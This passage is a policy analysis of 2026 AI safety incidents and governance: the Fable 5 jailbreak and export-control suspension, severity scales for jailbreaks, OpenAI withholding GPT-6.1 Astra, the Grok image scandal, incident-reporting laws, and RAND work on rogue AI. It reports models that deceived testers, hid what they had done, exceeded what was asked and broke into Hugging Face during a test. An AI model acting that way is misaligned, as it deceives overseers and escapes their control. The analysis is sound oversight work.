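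The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic would therefore have had to block a French engineer in Chicago as well as users in France. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the only way to obey immediately was to switch off both models for all customers. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

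It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

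The government could reply that a model's answers can leak the technology itself, because rivals can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this practice, called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument unconvincing because the deemed-export rule deliberately leaves out the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though programmers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

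The letter was also broader than its stated grounds. One of them was a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreigners, including those from close allies. Nationality is a poor guide to danger in any case. Read literally, the order would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak while stopping a Canadian hospital's security team from using Fable 5 to fix its software.

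In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for the order. Export law has long covered software and other intangible technology, and if a jailbreak might give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of acting quickly, but it doesn't show that the department had the legal power to act.

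No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore try issuing a similar order again, and the developer that receives it won't know whether it is lawful.

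### How serious was the jailbreak?

Nobody disputes that the jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, but people disagree about whether this gave an attacker anything new.

Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards block as a precaution.

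Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the findings. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and saw no risk that other public models didn't also pose. He said almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the order had a factual basis, according to the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

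These tests show that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but a jailbreak that works on easy tasks might also work on hard ones that only a Mythos-class model can do. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak opened up the model's full hacking abilities, while Anthropic says it exposed none that were unique to Mythos. An outside laboratory could settle the disagreement by trying the jailbreak on much harder targets, but neither side has published such a test.

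The government has not published its evidence for the order. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is part of the same department. Anthropic says CAISI later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts had a high opinion of the safeguards whose failure was meant to justify the order.

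These tests are less relevant to the suspicion about China. If officials mainly feared that a hostile state would get Mythos, it hardly matters that weaker models could match one jailbreak of Fable 5. But a narrower order could have addressed that fear by limiting who received Mythos, as the earlier request about the telecommunications company had done.

### The repair and its price

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to train a new safeguard classifier to recognise the jailbreak. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

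With the repair, the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

Even a small increase in false alarms can affect many people. Suppose programmers send a million requests a day, and 100 of them use the jailbreak. A classifier that catches 99% stops 99 of those. If it also raises the share of innocent requests it blocks from 1% to 2%, it interrupts about 10,000 more of them every day, or roughly 100 for each attack it stops. That is a good trade if each attack could cripple a power company, and a bad one if each would only have found a flaw that any other model could find. (These figures are invented, because Anthropic has not given the real rate of false alarms.)

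The export order probably made it harder for Anthropic to fix the models, because it barred the company's own foreign employees from using them for two weeks. On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted those employees for Mythos 5, in the same letter that let selected American organisations use the model again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and federal agencies got access.

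As a result, Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was oddly back in use for a few days while the safer Fable 5 remained unavailable. This made some sense, since the government knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5. But Fable 5 had been the public version because it required less trust in its users.

By the time the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have a team watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock.

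### Fast, but was it right?

Private companies and the government each handled different stages of the response:

| Stage | Who did it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Amazon's researchers | At most 2 days from release |
| Deciding | The Commerce Department | About a day from Jassy's call |
| Containing | Anthropic | Under 5 hours from the order |
| Repairing | Anthropic, with Amazon and the government | Up to 18 days |
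| Recovering | The Commerce Department lifted the controls, then Anthropic restored access | 1 day |

The government decided to restrict the models in about a day, while OpenAI took 22 days after its first alert to stop the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But the order took effect so quickly only because Anthropic hosted the models, and it would have done little to restrict an open-weight model.

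Anthropic could also have switched the models off at 1 pm. It didn't, because it thought the danger was minor, and it carried out the containment only after the government overruled it. Whether this makes the government the first line of defence depends on whether there was a harm to limit, and the public evidence for one is thin. Nobody has reported an attack that used the jailbreak.

A mistaken shutdown can still be a sensible gamble at the time. Let *p* be the chance that a jailbreak is truly dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do each day, and *C* the daily cost of taking the model offline. Withdrawing the model is worthwhile if:

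p × H > C

If a day offline costs customers $20 million and a dangerous jailbreak would cause $1 billion of damage a day, then withdrawing the models makes sense whenever *p*, the probability that the jailbreak is dangerous, is above 2%. Officials who had just heard from Amazon and five other companies could honestly have believed it was higher. If the jailbreak had been as bad as they feared, waiting for certainty would have been a mistake.

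But *p* changes as people learn more, and in this case they could have learned a lot in a day. Anthropic said on the evening of the order that it had already compared the findings with what other models could do. CAISI could have repeated the comparison over the weekend. If the result had cut *p* to 0.5%, the expected harm in this example would have fallen to $5 million a day, a quarter of the cost of staying offline. The argument for stopping first therefore supports a few days offline at most, but Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks. By 16 June, talks had reached an impasse and the controls were still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan.

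Like the Commerce Department in June 2026, the regulators that grounded the 737 MAX acted before they were certain, but they had evidence from two crashes and hundreds of deaths, and they clearly had the power to ground it. The department had a disputed report, an untested legal theory and a rule about nationality that could not separate attackers from defenders. Its response was less accurate mainly because of that rule and the lack of any agreed way to judge a jailbreak. An extra day of deliberation would not have fixed the rule.

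In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

### OpenAI's quieter restriction

OpenAI faced a milder restriction two weeks later. It showed the government its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before releasing it. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it limited the model to about 20 government-approved customers. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

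The limit lasted 13 days, until OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, the release date listed by Box, a cloud storage company that offers it. Since the public had never had the model, no business lost a service it had already built into its work. A restriction before release therefore disrupts businesses much less than a recall, and it also gives the government more time to test. It isn't clear that the limit prevented any harm, because neither OpenAI nor the government has said what the approved customers found.

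The arrangement had no more basis in published rules than the order against Anthropic. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use new models. OpenAI had agreed to the limit, but the request was hard to refuse because OpenAI's main rival had lost its best models overnight two weeks earlier.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

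Software security teams can look up a flaw's severity score, like the 10 out of 10 for Log4Shell. Nothing similar existed for jailbreaks in June, which left Anthropic and the government arguing about whether this one was serious without a shared meaning of the word. At the end of the month Anthropic proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It rates a jailbreak on four things:

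- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0.

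Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so attackers would gain nothing from it.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would also have scored 0. That result is convenient for Anthropic, which wrote the scale just after losing this argument. Still, the scale would have improved the discussion on 12 June, because testers can check within hours whether other models can already do the same thing, but they can't determine that quickly whether a jailbreak is a national security threat.

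*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS four days before Anthropic's proposal, also uses four measures to score jailbreaks. The measures are similar to Anthropic's but add depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task that an AI agent carries out alone. The more important difference is that CNAS wants two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, to do the scoring. They would collect reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the result. The government would then have its own evidence before it sends an order, and wouldn't have to rely on claims from the developer or its rivals.

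Anthropic published its scale in early July as a first draft and asked for criticism. It also began inviting outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. It is unclear whether other developers or the government now use the scale.

### The unpublished framework

According to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, officials finished the voluntary framework by the executive order's deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions* listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

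Secrecy makes some sense for the tests of hacking ability, since publishing them would help developers train models to pass and show attackers what officials fear most. It makes much less sense for the procedure, because publishing who can order a withdrawal, what evidence they need and how quickly they must review it would let developers plan without helping attackers.

The framework is also less voluntary than its name suggests. In July, a member of Congress asked what would make the next developer cooperate, and Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The June orders give developers good reason to believe him, although the legal basis for those tools remains untested.

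## Will AI developers restrict a model when doing so costs them?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026 because the government ordered it to. Usually the government gives no such order, and the developer has to decide whether to restrict a product that people are paying for.

### Reasons to act and reasons to wait

A developer has selfish reasons to act early. Banks and hospitals won't build on a model they believe is dangerous, victims can sue, and in some countries regulators can fine the company. A scandal would come at a particularly bad time for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

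The same share sales also give developers a reason to delay restricting a model, since investors want growth. A restriction costs money immediately, while the harm it is meant to prevent might never have happened. Customers who depend on the model will complain, and some may switch to a rival permanently.

A developer also pays for only part of the harm it causes. The test for the Fable 5 shutdown compared the chance of danger times the daily harm, *p* × *H*, with the daily cost of staying offline, *C*. If the developer bears only a share *s* of the harm, its own test becomes:

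p × s × H > C

In the earlier example, a shutdown made sense if the chance of danger was above 2%. Suppose the daily cost is entirely the developer's own lost revenue, but the developer would pay for only 4% of the harm, which is roughly the share of the estimated losses from its outage that CrowdStrike has borne so far. Shutting down would then save the developer money only if the chance of danger was above 50%.

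Companies don't use this formula to decide, and damage to a company's reputation can cost far more than its legal bills. But the formula helps identify what could change their behaviour. Stronger liability raises *s*, and *C* falls if rivals restrict their models too, because customers have no better model to switch to.

### Two models held back

OpenAI twice slowed down its own models in 2026 without being ordered to. On 7 August it said it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had done this before, and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

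OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, while it strengthened its security. It held some larger training runs back for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, after a 27-day slowdown, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first only to businesses, so that they could fix flaws in their own systems (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

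OpenAI went further in its second decision, confirming on 28 September that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) adds that the model hid what it had and hadn't done during its tasks.

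This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch for safety. OpenAI could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day. But the sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because nobody outside the company depended on GPT-6.1, and GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to launch, since an assistant that lies about its work is a bad product.

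OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Compared with an October launch, OpenAI's customers waited 17 to 47 extra days for an improved model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on deception, so the company was evidently still checking for one of the faults that had led it to cancel GPT-6.1.

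Google held back its new Gemini 4 Argon in the same week that OpenAI held back a model, but for a different reason. Google worried that hackers would misuse the model, so it first gave access only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Google also gave the US government early access. The day before the announcement, Google's chief executive and other technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police the risks of their own systems.

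The restriction lasted about two weeks, until Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google was then trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Two weeks with the model may have helped defenders find serious flaws before attackers could use it too, but defenders had little time to repair those flaws, judging by how slowly owners patched Log4j.

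Both companies acted before the public had the model, so their decisions don't show what either would do about a popular one that customers already relied on.

### Grok, day by day

The clearest recent case of delay involved Grok, a chatbot that was already in use. Its maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit any picture posted there. Many asked it to undress women, or to put them in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok publicly posted the results, some of which showed children.

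The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The table separates public authorities' actions from the company's.

| Date | Public authorities | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 24 December 2025 | | X introduces the editing feature |
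| 2 January 2026 | India gives X 72 hours to act; French ministers alert prosecutors | An xAI employee says the team is looking at tighter safeguards |
| 3–4 January | | Musk, then X, warn users against making illegal images |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X | |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok | |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline for an answer | First restriction: on X, only paying users can generate images |
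| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Second restriction: X stops all users from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 15 January | Ofcom welcomes the change but continues its investigation | |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | |

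xAI imposed both restrictions after regulators had stepped in. The first came a week after India's order but before any country had blocked Grok, and the second came after two countries had blocked it and Ofcom had opened a formal investigation. The timing doesn't prove that regulatory pressure caused the restrictions, because xAI may have started work on a better filter by 2 January. But xAI could have suspended the feature while it built the filter.

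The company knew about the problem by 2 January at the latest, but took twelve more days to restrict the feature for everyone on X. Noticing the problem had been the main difficulty with Anthropic's hacking tests, but it was not here. OpenAI had dealt with its over-flattering version of GPT-4o within about four days of releasing it, without a regulator having to ask.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, roughly 270,000 a day. The group has an old legal dispute with X, and its definition of sexualised includes people in swimwear, so not every image was abusive. Even if only one in ten was, each day of delay would have added about 27,000 abusive images.

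The first restriction also preserved revenue. A spokesman for the British prime minister complained that it made creating unlawful images a premium service. People could still use the image tools free in Grok's own app and on its website. The second restriction was incomplete too. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 prompts, including some in which they had said the person didn't consent.

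Musk's views may explain the delay better than revenue does. He has long objected to restrictions on what people can post, and he accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. A developer whose owner dislikes safeguards may delay them even when adding them would be profitable, and the usual arguments about reputation won't do much to persuade that owner.

The regulators did best with quick, informal steps. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened its formal investigation a week later. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened an investigation into X* explains that if Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, and that in the most serious cases a court can order measures that disrupt X's business. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed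 the case as open on 14 October, nine months after it began.

Britain's Online Safety Act also fitted the problem badly. It covers illegal material that people share on a social network, but it doesn't cover every chatbot, and Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. In the United States, the 48-hour removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act didn't bind platforms until May 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia quickly blocked access to Grok, but this also cut off everyone who was using it for something harmless.

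### Doubts among the staff

A developer's employees can push it towards caution, since they see test results first and are hard to replace. On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report, said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in tests.

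Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's answer is right but incomplete. It is right because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, but internal use also weakens the incentive to be careful. A company that withholds a model from customers loses sales, but it can still use the model to write code and do research, and no customer will notice if the model misbehaves. Neither reply included a commitment to a particular step or date.

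### Pausing alone or together

Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Axios reported that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. The company argued that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

This argument has some force, because a pause by one company doesn't remove the danger if a rival releases something similar a month later. It is also very convenient, because any developer can use it at any time. OpenAI's slowdown in August was a small test. Axios noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. OpenAI slowed down anyway and still released GPT-6 Astra within a month, so a short pause is survivable, but this is little evidence about a year-long one.

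A joint pause would keep developers from losing ground to each other, but competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They argue that the companies' leaders had in effect made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

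Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement. American courts generally require more than similar behaviour by rivals, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not behaved alike in August. An explicit agreement to pause would be legally riskier. In a 1978 US Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected that defence because judging whether competition is good for safety is a matter for Congress.

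AI developers could argue that a short pause to fix a specific danger differs from a ban on price competition, but no court has ruled on that argument. The uncertainty can discourage them from talking to each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work needn't wait for one.

Altman is probably right about most of it. Companies can share a jailbreak or a test method without agreeing on release dates, and in 2014 American antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Amodei's request matters more for a pause. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.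 Regulators could state, for example, that rivals may jointly delay a release for 30 days while an outside body tests for a named danger. Companies would then know what was allowed and couldn't use safety as an excuse to keep prices high.

### The reporting clocks

Governments can't respond to an incident that a developer keeps quiet about, so several laws now require reports.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force? |
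|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes, for companies that signed |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days | |
| | A death | 10 days | |
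| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU's code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are following the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

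The reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident or establishes that one has happened, so they don't cover discovery, which is the slowest stage. Anthropic took more than two months to discover that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a 24-hour reporting rule would not have shortened that. A deadline might even discourage a company from searching its old records, since it only has to report the incidents it finds.

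The triggers also leave gaps. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't have qualified under the first rule, because it hurt nobody, and might not have under the second, because it began in a test.

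The EU code is broader because it includes cyberattacks. OpenAI linked its models to the break-in on 20 July. A five-day deadline would therefore have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the break-in began. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, four days before that deadline. It is debatable whether the code covers a research model that the company never meant to release.

These reporting laws add almost nothing when a scandal is public and moves fast. Grok's images would not have met California's definition of a reportable incident. They might have counted as serious harm to people's rights in the EU, but if the 15-day reporting period had started on 2 January, the report would not have been due until 17 January, three days after the second restriction.

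Legal duties may do more about dangers that outsiders can't see. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This is one of the few legal duties that would still apply if companies kept their strongest models to themselves.

California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for any company the law counts as large (the threshold is $500 million a year). The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

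### What the recipient could do

Under California's SB 53, developers send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. The office can warn hospitals and power companies, but the law gives it no power to make a developer restrict a model. Under New York's RAISE Act, reports will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator. An early version of the act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

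The European Commission has more authority. Since August 2026 it has been able to request that developers restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine those that refuse. But the EU AI Act sets out a process of information requests, evaluations and discussions, with no emergency timetable. The Commission has not yet shown how quickly it could act on an urgent report outside working hours.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by the research institute RAND Europe, considered a much worse emergency, in which people lose control of an AI system. It found that governments and developers had no shared definition of such an incident. Without one, a developer may not know when to alert the government, and an official may not know how seriously to take the alert. The report recommended agreed warning signs, and plans for who takes over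 as an incident gets worse.

RAND also ran exercises in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), cyberattacks have killed people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. If a hostile state is behind the attacks, the president might retaliate, but if an AI system is acting by itself, the same state might be a useful partner in shutting it down. A developer's records could help establish who is responsible, which is a good reason to arrange access to them in advance. An exercise can show what information real officials would be missing, though it can't predict what they would do.

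Governments have poor options once a model has spread beyond its developer's servers. In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue AI. He found that none could be relied on to work, and some would do enormous damage themselves. A government that receives a report while the developer still controls every copy has much better options, so an early report of a near miss could be more useful than a complete report of a disaster.

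Few of the reporting rules apply to near misses. When OpenAI found faults in GPT-6.1 Astra during testing and cancelled the release, there was no incident to report, though officials would have learned a lot from the test results.

Some of the preparation would take little effort. Officials and developers could rehearse an emergency together and exchange phone numbers for people who will answer at night. After the June 2026 order, officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company's chief executive had been reachable that afternoon.
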